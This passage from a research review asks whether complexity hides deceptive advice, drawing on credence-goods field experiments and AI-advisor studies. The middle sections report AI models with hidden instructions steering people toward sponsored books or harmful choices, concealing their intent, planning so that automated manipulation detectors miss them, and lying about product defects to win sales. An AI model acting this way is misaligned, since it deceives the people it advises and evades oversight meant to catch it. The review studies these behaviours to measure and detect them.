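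In a related 2008 experiment by Timothy Behrens and colleagues, participants chose between two options and could learn from both their own rewards and another person's suggestions. The experimenters made each source stable at some times and changeable at others. Brain scans showed that neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex tracked how changeable the two sources were. The researchers concluded that people can learn the value of advice through the same kind of process they use to learn about rewards.

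If that is right, this kind of learning is better for spotting bad advice than for identifying a dishonest advisor. An advisor who becomes hostile can produce the same series of errors as one who becomes incompetent, and a learner who records only errors will treat the two alike.

Both experiments also gave participants prompt, repeated feedback. A participant in a laboratory can receive seven pieces of advice in a few minutes, but a client who sees a financial adviser once a year would need seven years to receive as many.

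### Taxis and computer repairs

Field experiments with credence goods measure how often sellers cheat when they expect the buyer not to notice. Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) had assistants take 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. They were more likely to manipulate the bill for foreigners, who seemed not to know the fare rules either. Drivers apparently chose the type of fraud based on what each passenger couldn't check.

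The rides were no more complex for a foreigner than for a local. Drivers treated passengers differently because of how much the passengers appeared to know, which fits the explanation based on how hard advice is to verify. But the assistants posing as passengers knew they were in an experiment and were recording the drivers' behaviour, so the study can't be used to estimate how many real tourists would notice a detour.

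Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with the same simple fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but more than 80% higher if the customer mentioned that insurance would pay. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and charges for work the shop had not done. A survey of repair shops suggested that this happened because insured customers care less about keeping the cost down. The fault was equally complex in both cases, so the amount of cheating can change even if the difficulty of detecting it does not.

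In a later experiment published in 2023, the same three researchers tested whether customers could protect themselves by looking up the fault online. Customers who told the shop the correct diagnosis paid no less than those who offered none, and customers who gave a wrong diagnosis paid more than twice as much. Looking for information before seeing an expert can therefore backfire, possibly because a wrong diagnosis shows that the customer cannot check the expert's work.

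### When the seller is unsure too

The researchers in the computer experiments knew what was wrong because they had caused the fault, but a doctor or mechanic may honestly misdiagnose a problem. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues studied this in a laboratory market in 2020. When sellers could not be certain what a buyer needed, buyers received the right service less often and fewer sales took place, which hurt honest sellers as well as buyers. These results partly match what the rival view about general wariness predicts, although buyers may also have stayed away because the service was worth less to them. The drop in sales does not show whether buyers became worse at telling honest sellers from dishonest ones.

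In a field experiment, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists in Switzerland. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Some of these dentists may have been dishonest because they wanted the fee, and others may have sincerely misread the tooth or preferred to be cautious. The researchers could not be certain which explanation applied to which dentist, even though they knew the patient needed no treatment.

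Two randomly chosen dentists would disagree on this case about 40% of the time, which makes it fairly ambiguous by the measure in the opening section. But some of that disagreement may come from dishonesty, so researchers who measure ambiguity by asking experts for their opinions need experts who have nothing to gain from the answer.

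## Experiments that vary how hard the AI-advised task is

Experiments with human advisors gave no reliable evidence that people depend more on advice when a task is hard. AI advisors make this question easier to study because researchers can decide in advance which answers will be wrong. In most experiments with AI advisors, the AI makes mistakes, but the researchers don't ask participants whether it is working against them. These experiments test how well people spot bad advice, not how well they identify a dishonest advisor.

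### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice exam questions each, on subjects from biology to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, with instructions to defend whichever answer it received. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, and another model, GPT-4o, graded the difficulty of the questions.

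| Difficulty | Mean trust in wrong answers | Mean trust in right answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | 1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | −0.20 |

Trust in wrong answers rose by about a point from easy to hard questions, while trust in right answers fell by about half a point. If people had only become more deferential or more wary, both would have moved in the same direction, so this is a loss of sensitivity, meaning that people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points, so d′, which measures this sensitivity, was about 0.7 on easy questions and close to zero on medium and hard ones.

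Nearly all the loss came between easy and medium questions. Once people could no longer judge an answer for themselves, making the questions harder had little further effect.

On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones by only a fifth of a point, though the difference was statistically significant. The test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so a few unusual questions could have produced this result.

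The wrong answers always came with an explanation meant to persuade. Fan and colleagues had no comparison group in which an AI made the same errors in good faith, so the results cannot show how much the persuasion added to the difficulty of the questions.

### Subjects and prior knowledge

The results also differed sharply by field.

| Field | Mean trust in wrong answers | Mean trust in right answers |
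|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that facts and figures can make explanations in medicine and business seem authoritative, while people can follow the reasoning in mathematics or law and notice when it fails. This account does not fit politics and history very well, since many history questions are as factual as biology questions. The participants may simply have known more history than medicine.

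Another possibility is that the fields differed in difficulty. In mathematics, law and history, the ratings look much like those for easy questions in general. Fan and colleagues gave each participant a balanced mix of subjects and difficulty levels, but some subjects could still have had a larger share of easy questions than others. They did not adjust the difficulty results for subject.

Judging from the averages, about three in ten of the wrong answers were to easy questions. If all of those had been in mathematics, law and history, difficulty alone would explain about two-thirds of the gap in trust in wrong answers between those fields and the other three. Subject could likewise explain most of the apparent effect of difficulty. The real overlap is probably much smaller, but the two effects are not fully separate. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings add to the uncertainty, because a question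 it rates as hard may be easy for someone who studied the subject at school.

Participants also gave a reason for each rating. They cited the explanation itself about 65% of the time, equally often for right and wrong answers. In those cases, mean trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, so the explanations barely helped them tell the two apart. When participants relied on their own knowledge instead, mean trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

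Knowledge therefore seems to protect people, though not completely. Even participants who said they were relying on their knowledge rated wrong answers above the middle of the scale. They chose this reason themselves, so the comparison partly reflects which questions they happened to know. Expertise also helped only partly in a study of tutoring decisions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that when the AI suggested a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

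### Trust ratings and decisions

We can't tell from a mean rating of 4.73 how many people would have acted on the answer. The participants never had to answer the questions themselves, and they lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer. The sample question that Fan and colleagues published also asks how much people trust the *explanation*. Someone might find an explanation clumsy and still accept the answer, or admire the explanation but check the answer anyway.

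Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured *appropriate reliance*, meaning whether people accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. They argue that trust ratings cannot replace this measure, because someone who trusts an AI highly may still catch its errors, and someone who distrusts it may have no choice but to use it. Most of the studies recorded each person's answer before and after the advice, which shows what the advice changed.

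*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) varied how much information a trip-planning task involved and how unpredictable its outcome was. On complex and uncertain tasks, the 258 participants relied on the AI more, and less appropriately, but their stated trust in it did not change. In the exam-question study, trust did change with difficulty, so trust and reliance cannot be assumed to change together.

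A similar pattern can appear when a study measures people's answers instead of their trust. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. People who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. These questions were hard for the AI, but may not have been equally hard for people.

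### Mazes and the work of checking

Mazes come closer than exam questions to testing branching alone, because they need no special knowledge, have exactly one true exit and involve no luck. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave 340 people mazes that measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side and had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

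Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit, and they accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in small ones. The other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The drawn route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but in large mazes it reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

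Another 170 people received the route as a list of moves, such as left, up, right. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route drawn, and about as many as people who saw no route. The list contained the same information as the drawing, but following it through a maze takes much more work.

Drawing the suggested route through a large maze makes the suggestion easier to check without removing any wrong turnings. This supports the rival explanation that bad advice goes undetected because of the effort needed to check it, not because of complexity itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth it. Their participants earned a flat $4, so they had little reason to trace a long route. The drawn routes also visibly crossed a wall when they were wrong,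 whereas a dishonest advisor would try not to draw attention to the wall.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. As tasks become harder, a score for overreliance rises from about 0.02 to 0.38. This rise follows from the model's assumptions that checking takes more effort and catches fewer errors on hard tasks, and that the AI is wrong more often on them, so it is not evidence about how people behave.

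The simulation is more useful for showing that such scores can rise with difficulty even if users are no more careless than before, because the score counts the harm from wrong answers that users accept unchecked. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, and checking its answers isn't worthwhile. A user who sensibly accepts every answer still scores 0.15. Biswas also found that the score rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 when seeing others accept answers unchecked influenced simulated users. Researchers could test that prediction on real groups.

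### Errors people would have made anyway

Someone who gives a wrong answer after bad advice might have given it anyway. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) accounts for this with what Liu calls a stress test, which compares each person's answers before and after the advice. The researcher picks an ability worth protecting, measures it, introduces bad advice and measures it again. The test should also include good advice, because people who ignore everything an AI suggests would otherwise look resilient.

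Liu applied this method to the trip-planning data, looking only at cases where the AI was wrong. The share of final answers that were right ranged from 21% to 72% across the six versions of the task and seemed to depend heavily on complexity, but participants' first answers had already varied in much the same way. After Liu adjusted for those first answers, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (p = .119). Liu also found no sign that the unpredictability of the outcome changed how much harm the wrong advice did.

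This is consistent with the earlier finding that people relied less appropriately on the AI in complex tasks. A participant who already has the wrong answer and then accepts wrong advice has relied on the AI badly, but is no less accurate than before. Wrong advice lowered average accuracy only from 47.3% to 45.7%, and 258 people may be too few to show whether complexity makes such a small effect larger.

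The same problem affects the exam questions and the mazes, where nobody recorded an answer before the advice. In a large maze, a person who ignored the AI and guessed would still pick the wrong exit it recommended a quarter of the time. Part of the apparent effect of difficulty could therefore come from people who didn't know the answer and guessed.

### Art, dermatology and a sudden drop in quality

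Liu also reanalysed two studies in which each person made 24 judgments, five of them with wrong advice from an AI. In an art task, the wrong advice lowered accuracy on those cases by 17.2 percentage points, from 51.2% to 34.0%. In a dermatology task, it lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, from 51.0% to 43.9%.

Liu treats the gap between the art and dermatology results as purely descriptive because both the tasks and the participants differed. The art participants were not experts, while the dermatology participants had an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field. The gap therefore doesn't establish that ambiguity makes bad advice more harmful, even if art is more ambiguous than dermatology.

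The smaller loss in dermatology doesn't show that those participants were better at recognising bad advice. The table shows how often, on average, participants changed their answers.

| Task | Dropped a right answer after wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 33% | 31% |
| Dermatology | 15% | 10% |

People in the art task followed good and bad advice at nearly the same rate, while people in the dermatology task followed both less often. This difference seems to reflect how readily they changed their minds rather than how well they told good advice from bad. The comparison is rough because the cases the AI got wrong may also have been unusual in other ways. Within the art task, participants who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

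In a chess study that Liu reanalysed, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty trials. Participants chose a good move 70% of the time before the drop, 21% over the next five trials and 33% over the last five. The positions had not become harder, since the moves participants chose before seeing the advice were about as good as in earlier trials. As in the trivia experiment, people adapted, but only after the advice had caused most of its harm.

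### Whether people forgive errors on hard tasks

Detecting deception also depends on what people conclude about the advisor after they notice an error. As in Benabou and Laroque's model, an error is weaker evidence of dishonesty when honest advisors often make errors too, as they do on hard tasks.

It is therefore reasonable to forgive errors more readily on hard tasks. But this gives dishonest advisors an obvious strategy of giving good advice on easy tasks and harmful advice on hard ones. A record of good advice on easy tasks would then be little reason to trust the advisor on a hard one.

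In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make this distinction, and registered their predictions in advance. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, and its failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

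In line with the first prediction, people bid less after seeing more errors, with an average bid of 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (averages of 23 and 25 cents, p = .161). The researchers had also expected this gap to widen when there were several errors, but it did not. A last prediction, that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as two additional errors on hard ones, held in one of two comparisons.

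This is weak evidence that people treat all errors alike, because Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about five cents and could have missed a smaller one. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' opinions of how useful AI is more than errors on hard ones. They also lowered bids more among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least after five errors. Two earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite also found that people judged an AI to be less accurate after it failed at something easy.

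If people hold errors on hard tasks against an advisor as much as errors on easy ones, the dishonest advisor's plan works less well, and honest advisors who take on hard tasks lose clients over ordinary mistakes. But participants in this experiment always saw whether a diagram had failed. A client who receives bad advice on a hard question often doesn't find out it was bad, and so can't hold it against the advisor.

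### Which kind of complexity "difficulty" stands for

The exam questions are hard mostly because people lack the knowledge to answer them. Each question has one accepted answer, so there is little ambiguity, and the outcome doesn't depend on luck. Some hard questions may need more steps of reasoning, but others only need an obscure fact. The protective effect of prior knowledge also suggests that difficulty here mostly reflects missing knowledge. The exam results are therefore mainly evidence about the skill gap and the effort needed to verify advice, both of which researchers must hold constant to test the main hypothesis.

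The maze experiments come closest to testing branching, and the trip-planning task comes closest to testing volatility. A larger maze has more paths to search, but it also takes longer to check, and making the check easier reduced the effect. In the trip-planning task, people relied on the AI more, and less appropriately, when outcomes were unpredictable, but wrong advice did not do measurably more harm. None of the experiments varied ambiguity by itself or compared an honest but fallible AI with a dishonest one at each level of difficulty. Experiments with sponsored recommendations come closer to that comparison, because the AI in them has a sponsorship to conceal.

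A researcher could isolate the effect of branching by enlarging a maze without lengthening the route the AI suggests, and by drawing that route on every maze. The larger maze would have more wrong turns, but checking the suggestion would take no longer. If people still accepted more wrong suggestions in the larger maze, the time needed to check them could not be the whole explanation.

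## Experiments in which an AI advisor has a hidden goal

An AI model follows instructions that its user usually cannot see. For example, a company could tell its shopping assistant to favour certain products. Researchers have given AI advisors hidden instructions like these and, in some cases, asked people whether they noticed.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models.

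Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. *Detection accuracy* is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
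| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The two approximate figures are derived from other results in the paper. Random choices would have produced 20% in the first column. Even in another group that saw "Sponsored" labels, detection accuracy was only 35.1%.

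Most people who failed to identify the sponsored books had not noticed any bias. Those who did notice it could usually tell which books were sponsored. Of the books they named, 80.1% were sponsored when the chatbot persuaded openly and 68.0% when it hid its intent.

The neutral chatbot is the closest this experiment has to an honest advisor, although it listed sponsored books first. If we count the 10% of people who thought it was biased as false alarms, d′ is about 0.5 for the openly persuasive chatbot and 0.25 for the one that hid its intent. Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging whether a stranger is lying is also about 0.25.

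### Why hiding the sales pitch weakened it

The openly persuasive chatbot praised sponsored books and made the other books sound worse. It added warnings or caveats to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points. It also gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions more often, by 42 points. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these two tactics more. This link may not be causal, because the chatbot adapted its tactics to each conversation.

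When the chatbot had to hide its intent, it treated sponsored and other books more evenly. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in caveats fell from 55 to 38. It also did less to present sponsored books as a match for the reader's tastes. Together with differences in wording and length, these changes statistically accounted for over 90% of the drop in persuasion. Describing every book fairly gives people less to notice, but also less reason to pick the sponsored one.

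When the chatbot hid its intent to persuade, its influence and people's suspicion fell by about the same proportion. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly persuasive one led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, and about 13 more to notice bias. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the figures were about 14 and 5, both roughly 60% lower. A seller who meets each customer once would do better to persuade openly, but one who depends on repeat customers might prefer to hide the intent because, as in Sobel's model, credibility is worth keeping while there is more to gain from it later. Salvi and colleagues studied only one shopping session, so they could not test this.

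Choosing a book is a simple decision with few consequences, so manipulation can escape notice without much complexity. The choice is somewhat ambiguous, though, because no book is plainly the right one. Participants also couldn't easily check the advice, because the researchers asked them not to look the books up online. And they had little reason to be careful, since most took a dollar when the researchers offered it instead of their book.

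The experiment tests whether people can identify a dishonest advisor. It provides little evidence about whether they can spot bad advice, because sponsorship was random and a sponsored book might have suited the reader as well as any other.

### Public policy, investments and supplements

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared three topics in experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements.

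About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. One version of its instructions prohibited deceiving people or making up facts, and the other called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows what share of the people who began on the opposite side switched.

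| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

By this measure the AI was most effective in finance, where the manipulative version made the odds of switching 3.4 times as high as with the cards. The figure was 2.1 for public policy and 1.4 for health. The effect in health was small partly because the cards persuaded more people there than in the other two subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this was because the health cards looked like reviews from other users, and that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics may also have made it less engaging.

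The choice of comparison matters even more for people who were neutral or already agreed with the AI. In finance, 49% of them became much more committed after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 17% after reading the cards. In public policy, the figures were 56% and 47%, and in health they were 59% and 58%. The AI moved the smallest share of people in finance, but its advantage over the cards was largest there because the finance cards were unconvincing. Ranking subjects by the ratio of the AI's figure to the cards' is therefore a poor guide to where people are easiest to manipulate.

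The differences have no obvious link to complexity either. Every task was a choice between two sides or two products, so branching cannot explain the differences. The finance task was the most volatile, because the risky fund might gain or lose 25% in a year, but participants never saw any returns that could have hidden bad advice. Prior beliefs could plausibly explain why the AI changed fewer minds about public policy than about investments, since many people already have a view on facial recognition by the police and nobody had one on an invented fund. But they cannot explain the weak results in health, because the supplements were invented too.

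Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the AI's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, but did not ask whether it had a hidden goal. Average ratings were about 3.8 in finance, 3.6 in public policy and 2.9 in health. Participants doubted the AI's motives least in finance, where its advantage over the cards was largest. However, no group talked to an honest AI, and participants in the health task also found the AI repetitive and unhelpful, so their low ratings may reflect annoyance rather than suspicion.

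### Manipulative tactics that did not work

In the public policy conversations, another AI model counted the manipulative tactics. They appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds at nearly the same rate.

People were less likely to move towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. But if they hold up, someone who watches for emotional pressure will mostly catch the attempts that were less likely to work.

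Manipulative tactics may matter more in subjects other than public policy. In health, the AI advisor told to use them changed significantly more minds than the one with only a hidden goal. The researchers did not count tactics in health because they had checked the counting model only on public policy.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combined people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country change their answers, whatever the source.

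### Shopping advice and emotional advice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included an honest AI advisor, which the DeepMind experiments lacked. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations with one good option and three harmful ones. The "financial" situations were about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the emotional ones were about problems such as a conflict with a close friend.

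Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One version of the assistant tried to help them, another secretly steered them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. Afterwards, participants wrote their impressions, and the researchers counted how many said they suspected the assistant of trying to influence them.

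| Assistant | Shifted to a harmful option: financial | Shifted to a harmful option: emotional | Mentioned suspicion: financial | Mentioned suspicion: emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.8% |

(The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for the first two assistants, 35.8% and 62.3%.)

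Giving the assistant a hidden goal raised the rate of harmful shifts by about the same amount in financial situations (33 percentage points) as in emotional ones (30 points). Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate in financial decisions, perhaps because they think of AI as objective about numbers. But people with the neutral assistant also made more harmful shifts in the financial situations, so the shopping options may have been harder to choose between.

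Participants mentioned suspicion more often in the financial situations, even though they also made more harmful choices there. With the two manipulative assistants combined, 16 of 76 people mentioned suspicion in the financial situations, compared with 7 of 78 in the emotional ones. Chance could easily produce a gap almost as large.

If the gap is real, ambiguity might explain it. A shopper can see that a product has few reviews or work out that a subscription will go over budget. It is harder to show that advice about a friend is bad. People may also expect a shopping assistant to be selling something, but not expect that of an assistant that offers emotional support.

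Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the results. Participants rated their familiarity with each topic before the conversation, and these ratings did not significantly predict harmful shifts in either kind of situation. However, with fewer than 120 people in each domain, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Stakes don't explain the results either, because every situation was imaginary.

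The list of tactics did not increase harmful choices. In financial situations, the share of participants who mentioned suspicion was about twice as high with the list as without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. The pattern still fits the public policy results, where extra manipulative tactics added little influence.

Volunteered comments are a weak measure of detection, since someone may suspect an assistant without writing it down. Newer experiments measure it more directly. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants could flag suspicious messages during the conversation, and the researchers separately recorded whether participants followed the AI's steering. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants say what they think the AI was trying to achieve before learning its hidden incentive. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026),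 1,035 Americans discussed everyday topics with a chatbot whose hidden incentive was either harmful to them or meant to support their wellbeing. An experiment that combined these features could measure hits and false alarms for each topic.

### Automated detectors and simulated users

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a hackathon project, varied the complexity of the situation but had no human participants. AI models played the users, the assistants and the detectors. The simulated users asked for advice in eight situations, which the researchers rated for complexity and stakes. A fifth of the assistants had instructions to lead the user to a decision that went against the user's goals.

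The detectors first gave a yes-or-no verdict on each conversation. They almost never accused an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones. They then scored each conversation for manipulation from 0 to 10. With a threshold of 2, they missed 20% of the malicious assistants. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the hits and false alarms with these scores.

| Situation | Complexity | Missed, yes or no | Missed, by score | False alarms, by score | d′, by score |
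|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine choices | Low | 79% | 14% | 0.7% | 3.5 |
| Travel planning | Medium | 76% | 16% | 0.6% | 3.5 |
| Technology and privacy | Medium | 71% | 26% | 0% | about 3.9 |
| Social relationships | Medium | 81% | 19% | 2.3% | 2.9 |
| Professional decisions | Medium to high | 82% | 24% | 2.0% | 2.8 |
| Ethical dilemmas | High | 67% | 15% | 7.4% | 2.5 |
| Financial decisions | High | 48% | 17% | 1.0% | 3.3 |
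| Major life decisions | High | 82% | 30% | 1.8% | 2.6 |

(The formula for d′ breaks down when there are no false alarms, so the figure for technology and privacy assumes half of one.)

The detectors' yes-or-no verdicts count against the hypothesis that complexity makes deceptive advice harder to detect. The detectors did best on financial decisions, which the researchers rated as highly complex, and poorly on simple questions such as what to have for lunch. Pi and colleagues suggest that manipulation in financial advice leaves clearer signs, such as misleading claims about an investment.

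The scores fit the hypothesis better. Sensitivity was lower for ethical dilemmas and major life decisions than for routine choices and travel, although financial decisions were again an exception. The two methods gave different results partly because the yes-or-no detectors flagged so few assistants that they probably caught only the most blatant manipulation. Neither result is strong evidence about complexity, because the researchers rated complexity by their own judgment and the stakes rose along with it. The researchers also picked the threshold of 2 because it worked best on these same conversations.

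When the malicious assistants planned a strategy before speaking, their manipulation scores fell but the simulated users accepted their advice more often. With one extra exchange, acceptance was 5.6% without a plan and 35.8% with a plan. Concealment and influence therefore increased together, unlike in the bookshop. Assistants without a plan were easy to improve on because they tended to contradict the user's goal openly, which is neither subtle nor persuasive.

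Experiments with simulated users and AI detectors can't show whether people would notice the manipulation or follow the advice. A simulated user has no money to lose and no experience of salespeople. An AI detector reads a whole conversation looking for manipulation, which few people do when they ask for advice.

### When AI models choose to mislead

How often advisees encounter deception also depends on how often advisors attempt it. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) measured this in 13,590 scenarios with six AI models and no human advisees. They varied how strongly the instructions discouraged or permitted manipulation, what the model stood to gain, and "difficulty", by which they mean how much the model needs to manipulate to succeed, not how complex the situation is.

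In the sales task, a model tried to sell a product to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions. The researchers compared the model's answers with a list of the product's features and known defects. The task was easy when the product was good and hard when it was defective, because honest answers about a defective product would lose the sale. The buyer asked the same questions in both cases.

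Difficulty had the strongest effect in this task, in debates about factual claims, and in a committee where the model secretly favoured one candidate. Instructions mattered most in a resource-sharing game and an email-sorting task. In a bargaining game, the strongest influence was a penalty for overstating a private valuation. When the penalty exceeded any possible gain from lying, five of the six models almost stopped lying, but the sixth barely reacted. The drop in lying among the five fits Benabou and Laroque's argument for limiting what a dishonest advisor can gain.

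How much a model manipulated in one task barely predicted how much it manipulated in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models for each task by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. Between pairs of tasks, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in the sales task. A company that tests an AI advisor on one kind of question therefore learns little about how it will behave on another.

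These experiments suggest that deception is more common when the truth would lose a sale, but they don't show whether buyers would catch the lies. Buyers of bad products may miss more lies because they hear more of them, even if they are just as good at detecting each one. Similarly, if complex financial products attract more dishonest sellers, a large number of undetected frauds would not by itself show that complexity makes each fraud harder to detect.

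## Evidence from financial advice and investment fraud

People who invest their savings have more at stake than people choosing a book in an experiment. Regulators and courts keep records of what goes wrong, but only of the misconduct that somebody found:

known fraud rate = true fraud rate × share of frauds detected

Suppose a regulator finds fraud in 2% of simple products and 2% of complex ones. If it detects half of the frauds in simple products but only a fifth of those in complex ones, the true rates are 4% and 10%. A low rate of known fraud in complex products could therefore mean that fraud is rare or that it is well hidden.

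### The fraud that nobody finds

Economists can estimate how much fraud stays hidden if an event suddenly makes detection more likely. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as such an event. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, when a scandal broke at its client Enron, an energy company. Journalists, new auditors and investors betting on falling share prices then examined Andersen's other clients closely. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

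Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose the figures were 3% and 1%, and both groups had committed fraud equally often. If the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud, the true rate was 3% and normal scrutiny detects a third of frauds. If it exposed only three-quarters, the true rate was 4% and normal scrutiny detects a quarter. Dividing the rate at other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients therefore gives an upper limit on the share of frauds detected in normal times. Dyck and colleagues calculated this ratio for four kinds of misconduct.

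| Kind of misconduct | Upper limit on the share detected |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud in class-action lawsuits | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the American regulator | 52% |

Using the first two, which best suit the method, Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of frauds are detected, with a range of 24% to 45%. They infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. In a 2014 draft, they had estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven committed fraud.

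The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and earlier studies had found no difference in how often the two groups corrected their accounts. It could still overstate hidden fraud if suspicion of Andersen led to accusations against honest companies. Dyck and colleagues left dismissed lawsuits and small settlements out of their first measure, but the cases they kept had ended in settlements, so no court had ruled on whether anyone meant to deceive. Their count is therefore more reliable for harmful misstatements than for dishonest managers.

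The estimate is an average over all large companies, so it does not show whether complexity makes fraud harder to detect. Researchers could test this by repeating the calculation separately for companies with simple and complicated finances. If complexity hides fraud, the jump in exposed frauds after Andersen's collapse should be larger among the complicated companies. This test would work only if the new auditors could understand the complicated accounts. Otherwise, those frauds would stay hidden and the companies would wrongly look honest.

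### Advisers with a record

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) collected the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. At some of the largest firms, the figure was over 15%. About a third of the advisers with a record were repeat offenders.

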